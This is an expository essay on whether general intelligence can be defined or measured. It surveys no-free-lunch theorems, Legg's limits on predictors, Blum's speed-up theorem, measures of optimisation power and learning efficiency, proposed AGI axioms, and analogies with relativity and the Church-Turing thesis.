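People read too much into the theorem. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian joke that showing an algorithm is better on a set of tests proves that it is worse on average over all other problems. This is mathematically correct, but almost all of those other problems are as patternless as coin tosses, so doing slightly worse on them doesn't matter.

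Without the equal weights, Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker theorem, that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. In the standard textbook version, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, any learner that sees at most half of the possible cases has an expected error above a quarter in some situation where another learner would make no errors. The theorem is about each learner's worst case and doesn't imply that the worst case is common.

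### Learning methods that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods cannot learn from data alone because they need a second input, which they call a model. In empirical risk minimisation, the simplest example, the user supplies a list of candidate rules, and the method picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If the crow's list is "grubs in every crevice" and "grubs in none", one look is enough to choose between them. With a different list, the same method would reach a different conclusion from the same look. The bias that the theorems require is in the list, and the method has almost none until someone supplies a list.

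Suppose we have a list of rules and examples drawn independently from one source. If we pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. For a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points, whatever the source. Picking the rule with the most mistakes converges just as reliably on the worst rule. So there is good reason to prefer the rule with the fewest mistakes, provided the list contains a useful one.

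Wolpert objects that such proofs count errors on cases the learner has already seen, and that they average over data the learner might have had instead of starting from the data it does have. He says that without an assumption about P(f), they imply nothing about unseen cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the two ways of counting errors often give nearly the same result in practice. The two positions are compatible. Under uniform weights, hardly any source fits any rule on a list of reasonable length, so the best rule on the list predicts little better than a coin flip, and a guarantee of doing nearly as well as that rule is of little use.

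Someone still has to justify the list, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to the philosopher David Hume's problem of why the past should be a guide to the future. They also say that deep neural networks fit their account less well. A network can represent an enormous range of rules, and nobody has written down which ones it tends to learn.

### Do real problems share their patterns?

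Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, investigated what neural networks favour and whether real data have the same character. They first proved their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels in a large dataset are random, then almost certainly no model much shorter than the dataset can fit them appreciably better than chance, even if the model is chosen with the labels known. They then used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, storing each network plus the corrections needed to recover the labels. For most of the datasets, this took much less space than storing the raw labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random.

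In one experiment, they took tables of data, such as records of advertisement clicks and flight delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on the resulting pictures. The network predicted well even though the pictures had no shapes or edges for it to exploit. They also calculated an upper limit on its error from its mistakes on the training data and the compressed size of the trained network. This limit was close to its actual error rate on new data. So a general preference for simple rules seems to explain most of the network's success, and its design for images seems to explain very little.

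Language models show the same preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 showed a stronger preference for the simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, produced simple binary sequences far more often than coin tosses would, so some of the preference comes from the network's design.

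Wolpert had already replied to an earlier argument of this kind. He wrote that anyone who favours short programs has assumed a particular P(f), and that algorithms naturally differ once someone assumes a P(f). He is right, and Goldblum and colleagues can agree with him, because they claim that the assumption fits the data people actually have. Their evidence for this is good but not neutral, because people tend to compile a dataset when they already expect its labels to be predictable. Such datasets leave out much of what happens in the world. Goldblum and colleagues also concede that transformers can't carry out some simple algorithms, because they do a fixed amount of computing per input.

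Salamon and colleagues argue, without relying on neural networks, that if a kind of general intelligence helps with many learning tasks, those tasks must share a matching "general intelligibility". A crow can use one method to learn about grubs, hawks and the habits of other crows only because these things have some regularity in common. That regularity might be just that simple patterns tend to continue, or that similar causes have similar effects. If each part of the world had its own kind of regularity, shared with no other part, a learner would need a separate device for each. Cosmides and Tooby picture the mind roughly this way, as a set of separate devices.

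A theory of general intelligence would therefore have to be partly a theory of the world. The theorems leave open the empirical question of whether the shared regularities are strong enough to support a single method. Salamon and colleagues apply this question to people, asking how much of human success comes from tuning to special circumstances and how much from a general ability to work out whatever is there.

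### A sequence that defeats its predictor

The no-free-lunch theorems include worlds with no pattern. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) excludes these and considers only sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes the digits so far and always produces a guess at the next one, with no limit on time or memory. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

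By this standard a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million random digits come first. Legg wanted to know whether a simple predictor could learn *every* sequence up to some high level of complexity. The answer is no, and the proof is short:

1. Take any predictor p. Run it to get its guess, write down the opposite digit, and repeat forever. If p is "repeat the last symbol", with 0 as its opening guess, the first digit written is 1. The next guess is 1, so the next digit is 0, and the result is 101010... The predictor never gets a single digit right.
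2. A program can generate this contrary sequence, because it only has to run p and flip the answer. It consists of p plus a fixed number of extra bits, c. The complexity of the sequence is therefore at most that of p plus c.
3. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n.
4. Putting these together, the complexity of p is greater than n − c.

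So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. Making the predictor random doesn't help, because the contrary sequence can always continue with the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than random guessing.

The trick in step 1 goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Carnap's logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, generalises it and concludes that no universal method of learning exists. Solomonoff's own method avoids Legg's result only by being uncomputable. Programmers can always improve a predictor, for example by making the repeater recognise 101010..., but the improved version also has a contrary sequence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot in which, for every learner, another is strictly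 better. These results differ from the no-free-lunch theorems, in which all learners perform equally well.

Legg also showed that predictors of roughly this minimum size exist. Some programs of up to n bits go on printing digits forever and others get stuck, and no general procedure can determine which are which. But a predictor that is given the number of programs that keep going can run them all side by side until that many have printed enough digits, then predict the next digit using one that agrees with the data so far. It makes only finitely many mistakes. Writing down the number takes about n bits, which is nearly the whole length of the predictor. The predictor must have those bits from the start because it can't learn them from the sequence.

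A learner in our world would almost certainly never meet one of the sequences that make this necessary. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program computes in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. The troublesome sequences take longer than that, and he calls them "practically impossible to compute". A wood full of grubs would have to carry out some such computation to confuse a crow. But the short predictor is too slow to help the crow. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, which could mean about 10⁶⁰ steps by the hundredth digit. The difficulty in worlds like ours is therefore speed, which the proof leaves out. Legg suggested restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and expected the analysis to become much harder.

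### What Legg proved about Gödel

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can do arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg applied a similar argument to predictors. He proved that any consistent formal system able to express the statement "p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n" has a threshold m. For every n above m, the system cannot prove the statement about any program p, even though it is true of infinitely many programs.

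The proof uses a program that searches all possible proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn everything up to n, and then prints that predictor. This program is short, because it needs only the rules of the system and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. If the search succeeded, the predictor would have low complexity, because a short program had produced it. But any predictor that can learn everything up to n has a complexity of about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The argument also assumes that the system never proves that a predictor can learn everything up to n when it can't. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but he doesn't show the calculation.

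Legg concludes that mathematics cannot discover these algorithms, and that building very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. His theorem rules out only a proof that a particular predictor of this kind meets the full standard. Someone could still write one, by luck or by experiment, and it would work. Weaker guarantees are still possible, and Legg's short predictor for quickly computed sequences has one. Nobody needs a crow or a language model to master every sequence of 1,000 bits, some of which would take longer than the age of the universe to generate.

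Legg also writes that "Elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist." By a constructive theory he means, in effect, a full description of a prediction algorithm, and in that sense he is right. But his own recipe for a powerful predictor takes a paragraph to explain, apart from the value of one very long number, which accounts for nearly all of the recipe's length. People who want a general theory of intelligence usually want the principle behind the recipe, which is short.

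### Problems with no fastest program

Blum proved in his speed-up theorem that for any computable degree of speed-up, however large, there is a computable function with yes-or-no outputs such that every program for it can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that degree on all but finitely many inputs. If the speed-up is exponential, then where one program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large input, another takes at most 1,000. That second program can be sped up in the same way, and so can every program after it.

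The chain of faster programs can be endless, even though no program can run in less than one step, because each program only has to be faster than the last on all but finitely many inputs. Each may be slower on some early inputs, and the improvements begin later and later along the chain, so on any single input they eventually stop. (For any finite set of inputs, one can just store the answers in a table.) Blum later showed that no mechanical procedure can turn every program for a function into one that is significantly faster in this sense, so there may be no systematic way to find a faster program even where one exists.

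The theorem rules out defining perfect intelligence as solving every problem with the fastest program for it, because some problems have no fastest program. But Blum constructed his functions specifically to have this property, and the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary problems share it. For example, the standard methods for sorting a list by comparing two items at a time are already within a constant factor of the fewest comparisons possible.

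A general method for automatically finding efficient programs does exist in theory. Salamon and colleagues describe one that Hutter published in 2002. For any problem in a given class, its running time is within a factor of five of the best bound provable in a fixed formal system, plus a constant. That constant is so large that this method, too, is useless in practice. Hutter's result doesn't conflict with Blum's, because Hutter compares his method only with programs whose speed can be proved.

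Salamon and colleagues also take Blum's work to suggest that no finite intelligence could gain predictive insight into every possible system, since the fastest way to predict some physical processes may be to let them run. This may be true, but the conclusion needs further assumptions about physics, because Blum's theorem is about the running times of programs for a fixed function and involves no learner or environment.

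### Limits that hold for every learner

These theorems against universal methods don't show that a universal theory is impossible. The argument about the three crevices doesn't depend on the crow's brain, so it applies equally to a chess engine or a language model. Legg's bound on the size of a predictor holds for anything a computer could simulate. Thermodynamics also has a general result of this kind. It rules out perpetual motion in every engine without describing how any one engine works, and physicists count that as one of its main achievements.

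These laws are quantitative as well as general, but they predict little until someone specifies what the world is like. Wolpert and Macready's sum gives an algorithm's exact performance if one knows the probability distribution P(f), but nobody knows it for the crow in its wood. Wolpert says that even scientists' trust in cross-validation must correspond to some P(f). Hardly anyone questions that trust, yet he knows of no one who has managed to write the distribution down.

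## Can intelligence be measured without first choosing the tasks?

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them, but they still had to choose a reference machine, which determines how much each task counts. Other researchers measure things such as how small a target a system hits, how quickly it learns new skills or how much searching it saves. These measures don't start from a list of tasks, but each requires someone to supply a weighting, a goal or a point of comparison, and that choice can determine which of two systems scores higher.

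### Counting bits of optimisation

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, judges a system by how far it steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. This takes two ingredients: a ranking of the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, and a measure of how much each outcome counts. In the simplest case they all count equally. One then finds what share of the outcomes are at least as good as the one the system achieved:

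optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

Each halving of the share adds one bit. Suppose a box of grubs has ten latches, each with two positions, and opens in only one of the 1,024 possible settings. A crow that opens it scores 10 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target would score about 20 bits.

The crow's 10 bits depend on counting every setting equally. Suppose the latches are loose, and one knock in four leaves the box open. If we weight the settings by how often a knocked box ends up in them, the open one has a probability of 1/4, and the crow scores only 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls these weights a default distribution, and interprets it as what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. These two defaults can give very different scores. A chess engine that does nothing loses every game on time, so a win has a probability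 of zero and scores infinitely many bits. A win scores a finite number of bits if the default is to move at random, because a random engine occasionally beats a bad player.

The measure has one strength. If two systems have the same goal, the one with the worse outcome never ranks higher, whatever weights we choose. But a crow and a chess engine have different goals, so comparing them depends on how we weight the settings of the box and the results of the game.

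The formula also depends on what the system prefers. If we assume that a stone at the foot of a hill wants to lie in exactly that spot, it has hit a tiny target. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the puzzle that playing checkers seems to take no optimisation power, because a program can now play provably correct checkers as reliably as water runs downhill. That follows if the default is the program's own behaviour, but the program scores many bits if the default is random legal moves.

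In the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant says Yudkowsky's measure has little practical use and prefers Legg's approximation of universal intelligence. Another replies that the measure already accounts for resources such as computing time and memory. It does so only if the ranking of outcomes reflects the resources the system used, and whether it should is another choice someone has to make.

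### Learning quickly from little

A system scored on outcomes gets no extra credit for learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it as much as they like at any one task by building in knowledge or supplying practice. He instead measures how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to gain new skill.

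In his set-up, a system trains on situations from a task. At each step it produces a "skill program", sees how well that program did, and updates itself. When training ends, the last skill program has to handle new situations without any more help from the system. For example, the system might be a method for training networks to play games, and the skill program the network it produces for one game. If the task sets a required level of skill, the score (in slightly simplified notation) is:

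I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ω_T × θ_T × Σ p(C) × G / (B + E)]

θ_T is the required skill level, and ω_T is a weight that makes skills at different tasks comparable. The sum runs over the courses of training C that bring the system to that level, each with probability p(C). The other three quantities are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. G, the generalisation difficulty, is the part of that program that the shortest solution to the training examples doesn't supply. B is the part built into the system at the start, and E is what it gained from experience.

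Suppose two learners face a task with G = 0.6, and both start with B = 0.2. One reaches the required skill with E = 0.1 and the other needs E = 0.4. The fraction is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet deliberately includes the tasks in this formula. He holds that any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that the only scope researchers can now meaningfully assess is the tasks people care about. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and writes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". He also assumes a fixed universal machine for measuring program length. He claims that his definition is useful, but not that it is the one true definition.

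A fair comparison also requires a list of what the test-takers already know. Chollet takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. In this theory, people are born expecting the world to contain solid, lasting objects and agents with goals, and with a basic grasp of small numbers and space. His test may rely only on this innate knowledge, so it can't use words or even arrows. He says that a system with more built-in knowledge should not take the test, and that one with less will be at a disadvantage. By that rule, a language model trained on a vast body of writing probably should not take it, and a crow would be at a disadvantage wherever it lacks our innate assumptions.

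*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Chen instead defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions, which he hopes will allow fair comparisons between people and machines. But a crow that foresees a hawk's attack and a chess engine that foresees a sacrifice both predict well, so someone still has to decide which parts of the future matter and what counts as a benefit.

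### Two formulas from biology

In *A Theory of Intelligences*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg gives even minerals settling into a crystal a place at the bottom of the scale, because they reduce uncertainty. He breaks a goal into a chain of N subgoals, such as the moves of a chess game. He separates solving, which deals with the subgoals one at a time, from planning, which picks the path through them. With his symbols simplified, the main equations are:

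S = (1/N) Σ Rₙ × gₙ / aₙ

A = average information available on the path taken / average information available on the best path

I = S × (α + βA), with α + β = 1

S is the score for solving, and A is the score for planning. At subgoal n, the system gains gₙ of the aₙ available bits of useful information, and Rₙ is how much that subgoal contributes to the whole goal.

The weights α and β are positive constants whose values the theory does not specify. Suppose one crow scores 0.8 for solving and 0.5 for planning, and another scores 0.6 and 1.0. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the first crow leads by 0.76 to 0.6. If the weights are swapped, the second leads by 0.6 to 0.44. If they are equal, the crows tie. Hochberg acknowledges that any definition with several components is "frustrated by the arbitrariness of component weighting". He compares a pupil who guesses the right answer with one who uses a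 good method but slips at the end. The guesser scores higher on a multiple-choice test, but an examiner who reads the working may prefer the other pupil.

He also has a version that takes account of difficulty:

Î = C × I / Q²

C is the least information needed to achieve the goal, and Q is the ability of some benchmark population. If Q doubles, the score falls to a quarter. This doesn't change which of two crows scores higher at the same task, since both scores fall by the same proportion. But comparing a crow's foraging with an engine's chess requires a benchmark population for each task, and there is no obvious population to use.

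The equations describe one system pursuing one goal, and they give no result until the goal, its subgoals and their contributions are specified. Hochberg concedes that his framework is not yet readily testable or derived from first principles. It provides a common form for describing both crystals and chess players, but leaves most of the values in that form unspecified.

Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), propose a simpler score that compares a living system's search with a blind one:

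K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search / cost of the agent's search)

A crow that finds a grub in 10 pecks, where random pecking over the whole tree would take 10,000, has a K of 3. Chis-Ciure and Levin also apply K to amoebae moving towards a chemical and flatworms regrowing their heads, which no ordinary intelligence test could cover. But calculating K requires first choosing the possible states, which moves are allowed, how much effort each takes and where the search should end. If the random pecking covers only the rotten branch where the grubs live, it might take 100 pecks, and the same crow has a K of 1.

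### Does an agent have any intelligence on its own?

On one view, these formulas keep needing extra information because an agent on its own has no intelligence to measure. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. They argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include its surroundings, tools, other agents and a language.

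Barack and Jaegle begin with a battery, a wire and a socket. Together these will light any bulb screwed into the socket, but no one or two of them will, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit. They then describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. The first is looking for a museum in Manhattan with nothing to help him, and eventually gets there because the streets form a grid. The second has a notebook of directions and gets there quickly. The third has lost his phone in a wood and can't find his way back to his car. All three have the same impairment, and the notebook and the streets account for the difference between them. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to the man together with Manhattan, with or without his notebook.

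Barack and Jaegle discuss an objection that they call "profound". The objection is that a plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant, so the streets should not count as part of the navigator either. They answer that a piece of context belongs to the intelligent system only if it is specific to a type of task. By this rule the notebook is part of the system, but oxygen is not, because the man needs it just as much for tennis and mathematics as for navigation. Barack and Jaegle also want to include language, but it helps with a very wide range of tasks, so by their rule it looks more like oxygen than like the notebook.

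Hardly anyone would deny that performance depends on context, and this matters more for measurement than where the system's boundary lies. Barack and Jaegle illustrate it with Fred, a Stone Age toolmaker who makes the best axes of his time after a long apprenticeship, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort. Each would do badly on a test drawn from the other's world. Raising both from infancy in George's world wouldn't settle the comparison either, because Fred succeeded partly because of traits that might be of little use there, such as a willingness to obey a master for many years.

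They infer that intelligence is always particular to tasks, and that the intelligence of different agents is "incommensurable". They say that a suite of tests for general intelligence just defines another particular task, doing well on that suite, and that the same is true of Legg and Hutter's weighted sum. Yet they accept that anyone can compare agents by imposing a metric, so their claim is only that the facts about performance don't determine which metric to use. That seems right, but "incommensurable" is too strong. If the man with the notebook reaches every address in Manhattan sooner than he would without it, he is a better navigator with it, however we weight the addresses. Such clear cases exist only for restricted sets of tasks. Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality shows that there are none over all computable environments.

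### Nine axioms for artificial general intelligence

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to turn this dependence on tasks into theorems. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. He defines it relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. An agent then counts as AGI if it satisfies nine axioms:

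- **Breadth:** it succeeds at most tasks drawn from the distribution.
- **Adaptivity:** it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- **Transfer:** experience of some tasks improves its performance on others.
- **Compositionality:** it can usually do two tasks in combination if it can do each separately, without an explosion in the resources it needs.
- **Robustness:** permitted changes to a task rarely harm its performance much.
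- **Autonomy:** it can work from high-level goals.
- **Tool use:** it does better with tools than without.
- **Calibration:** its confidence matches its success rate.
- **Constraint adherence:** it rarely breaks the rules it has been set.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can satisfy the axioms under one distribution of tasks and fail them under another. He proves it by taking a task the agent does well and one it does badly, and putting all the probability first on one, then on the other. The theorem holds for any agent with a strength and a weakness, but it adds little because his definition already depends on the distribution.

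He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality. His proof doesn't show this, because only an agent that already fails as often as the breadth axiom allows is that fragile. Suppose the axiom tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%. Moving probability to a task it fails at will violate the axiom only if at least four percentage points move.

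In his theorem on robustness, he claims that an agent violates the robustness axiom if a change to the tasks harms its performance on any share of them, however small. This is a plain error, because the axiom allows some failures. If it allows harm to one task in a hundred, an agent harmed on only one in a million doesn't violate it.

The theorem on transfer bounds the gap between an agent's average performance on n practice tasks and its expected performance on new ones. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, the expected gap is at most √(2I/n), where I is the information the trained agent retains about the practice tasks. If I is 50 nats and n is 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.1. A small I makes the gap small, so the formula implies that good results on the practice tasks are then good evidence of broad ability, whereas Majumdar concludes that they are poor evidence.

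Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can take the code of any agent and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. He relies on H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem, which rules out such a procedure for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. But Rice's theorem is about programs with no limit on their running time, and Majumdar's agents have budgets. With finitely many tasks and a time limit, one could in principle run the agent on all of them and check. So his framework carefully sets out what a claim about AGI should specify, but it doesn't prove much.

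### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed publicly about the same issue in December 2025. LeCun had been arguing that human intelligence is specialised and shouldn't be called general. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

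Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out both positions a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They take "universal" to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as Legg and Hutter do. On their reading, Hassabis calls a system "general" if it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he holds that the human brain is general in this sense. They answer that people have neither kind of intelligence, because a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

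A brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. For example, a picture made of 300 dots, each black or white, has more possible versions than there are atoms in the observable universe. For almost every yes-or-no rule about these pictures, there is no shorter description than a list of the answers for each one. Neither a brain nor anything else in the universe could store such a list, so the argument shows that no physical system is general in this sense. It doesn't show that people are more specialised than they might have been.

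Hassabis's sense of "general" has a problem too. A patient person with unlimited paper could carry out any program they were given, but so could an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory, and nobody thinks this makes the laptop intelligent. Learning anything computable from data alone would be far more impressive, but no learner that a computer could simulate can do it, because for each one there is a computable sequence it fails to learn. If Hassabis thinks brains work by computation, his claim holds only in the weaker sense of being able to carry out any given program.

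Chen describes a similar confusion over probability, where Carnap found that people were using the word for two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. LeCun and Hassabis may likewise disagree less than they appear to. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", which sounds like he sees generality as a matter of degree, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn a very wide range of things.

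They also give other arguments for specialisation. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. People find walking easy and chess difficult, while computers find the reverse, as one would expect if evolution had tuned us for survival. And training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to show what a system can achieve by concentrating on one problem. They doubt that one AI could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialists could, unless it contained specialised parts. But they accept that tasks with a common structure can help one another. How often that happens is an empirical question that can't be answered from the no-free-lunch theorems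 they cite.

Stuart Armstrong made an earlier version of the case in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He pointed out that people would be hopeless at predicting a complicated Turing machine picked at random, and offered a toy model of why specialized minds might outperform general ones. In the model, a mind's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities. Suppose minds with abilities of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided mind is the best one to build. This result depends on the assumption of equal difficulty, which Armstrong presents as a possibility. He remained convinced that general intelligence was possible.

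One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power can predict random Turing machines. The commenter added that people specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced specialists. This range of skills is better evidence for Hassabis's side than the comparison with Turing machines, because it shows one kind of brain acquiring skills that its ancestors never needed, even if those skills cover only a small fraction of possible problems.

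Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. This is close to Chollet's idea, though they refuse to call it general and object to using people as the benchmark. But a system may learn languages quickly and juggling slowly, so measuring its overall speed still requires deciding how much each task counts. They include tasks beyond human ability only if those tasks have "utility", which they say they have not yet defined precisely. They regard this as a side issue, but it is the main problem for anyone who wants a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

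### Relative velocity

Defenders of a general theory have a good reply to all this. Velocity is relative too, and nobody takes that to show that there can be no general theory of motion. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second, on a train moving at 30, has a velocity of 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Neither figure is the true one. Mechanics is still general, because the same laws hold in both frames of reference and a simple rule converts one frame's values into the other's. At everyday speeds, one adds the velocity of the train. (Close to the speed of light, Einstein's rule replaces simple addition.)

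The reply succeeds against anyone who argues that there can be no general laws because scores depend on how tasks are weighted. For instance, Wolpert and Macready's formula for the performance of a search algorithm holds for any distribution of problems. But the comparison can also be tested. If weightings of tasks are like frames of reference, there should be a rule that converts an agent's score under one weighting into its score under another.

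In general, no rule can convert an agent's overall score under one weighting of the tests into its score under another, as an example from Barack and Jaegle shows. Agent A scores 1 on the first of two tests and 0 on the second, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. If the tests count equally, each agent has an overall score of 0.5. If the first test counts for three quarters, A has 0.75 and B still has 0.5. A conversion rule could not give both results, because it would start from 0.5 for both agents. By contrast, the train's velocity is enough to convert every passenger's velocity, and adding 30 to each never changes which of two passengers is moving forward faster.

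One can avoid choosing the tasks first by recording the agent's result on every task separately, then calculating any weighted score from those results. But this record is the catalogue of abilities that a theory was supposed to replace. It may be endless, and it can't be used to predict how the agent will do on a task that isn't in it.

Some rules limit how far a score can move when the weighting of tasks or outcomes changes. Changing the reference machine can multiply or divide a universal intelligence score by at most a fixed factor. If performance runs from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability from some tasks to others changes an agent's average by at most 0.01. Similarly, if no outcome's probability rises by more than a factor of 256, optimisation power falls by at most 8 bits, as happened to the crow with the loose latches. These rules are general, but they barely limit the score when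 the two weightings are far apart, as they are for a crow's life and a chess tournament.

An exact conversion would need an additional fact about the world. Suppose an agent's results on thousands of tasks all followed from a few underlying numbers, such as its memory and its speed of learning, together with known properties of each task. Anyone could then measure those numbers with a few well-chosen tests and calculate the agent's score under any other weighting. The rule for velocities depends on a fact of this kind, about how space and time behave. Researchers can find out whether agents have so few underlying numbers only by testing many different systems on many different tasks.

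## Is intelligence like computation, definable only by what a system does?

A general theory of motion is possible because a rule converts one observer's measurements into another's. The theory of computation didn't need such a rule. In the 1930s, logicians proposed several very different definitions of what can be computed, and all of them turned out to cover exactly the same cases. People who hope for a general theory of intelligence often have this success in mind. But the agreement is extensional, meaning that it concerns which outputs a procedure can produce from which inputs and leaves open what a procedure is.

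### Adding two and three in three ways

The logicians wanted a precise account of what a clerk can work out by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the usual conditions on a rote method. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions and produce its result in finitely many steps. A person must be able to carry it out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity.

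Each definition replaces this description with something exact, and simple addition shows how different the definitions are. A Turing machine can add 2 and 3 if its tape holds two strokes, a blank and three strokes. It fills the blank with a stroke and erases the last stroke, leaving five. The theory of recursive functions defines addition with two equations, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Applying the second equation three times and then the first gives 2 + 3 = 5. In the logician Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, the only operation is substitution. The number 3 stands for "do this three times", and adding 2 means doing it twice more.

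Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda calculus and the recursive functions define the same class of functions, meaning pairings of inputs with outputs, on the positive integers. Turing proved that his machines define this class too. According to the Church-Turing thesis, it contains every function anyone could compute by rote. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrei Markov and others gave the same class. Gödel was impressed, because what counts as provable or definable varies with the formal language. He called Turing's definition "absolute", meaning "one not depending on the formalism chosen".

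The logician Georg Kreisel pointed out that agreement alone could be a shared mistake. In the 1920s, the primitive recursive functions had already looked like a good candidate for the whole class of computable functions. These are roughly the functions a program can compute if it must fix how many times each loop repeats before starting that loop. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a clerk could compute but that isn't primitive recursive.

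Turing also argued directly from the limits of the clerk, who can tell apart only finitely many symbols, see only so many squares of paper at once, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. A machine can therefore match the clerk step by step. Gödel reportedly did not accept Church's proposal until he saw Turing's analysis.

The thesis covers only algorithms that work on symbols, so it leaves some out. Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, gives the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common measure of two lengths. The Greeks applied it to line segments as well as numbers, and nobody can write an arbitrary length on a Turing machine's tape.

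### Sorting a thousand items

Two programs can compute the same function with very different amounts of work. Bubble sort goes through a list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats this until the list is sorted. With 1,000 items, the first pass takes 999 comparisons, the second 998, and so on, for a total of up to 499,500.

Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Moschovakis (2000) proves in *What Is an Algorithm?* that the method never needs more than n × log₂ n comparisons for n items, or about 10,000 for 1,000 items.

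A purely extensional theory treats these two programs as identical. That works for deciding what a computer could ever do, but is a poor basis for a theory of intelligence if intelligence includes finding the answer without making half a million comparisons.

### When are two algorithms the same?

Bubble sort and merge sort are plainly different algorithms, yet Moschovakis (2021) acknowledged in *Elementary recursive algorithms* that there was still no generally accepted definition of an algorithm. He proposes that an algorithm is a recursive definition, and that machines merely implement it. His main example is merge sort, which one compiler may turn into a machine that sorts the left half first, another into one that sorts the right half first, and a third into one that sorts both at once. There is no more reason to identify merge sort with one of these machines than with another. The proof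 of the limit on the number of comparisons uses only the equations that define merge sort, and none of the machines.

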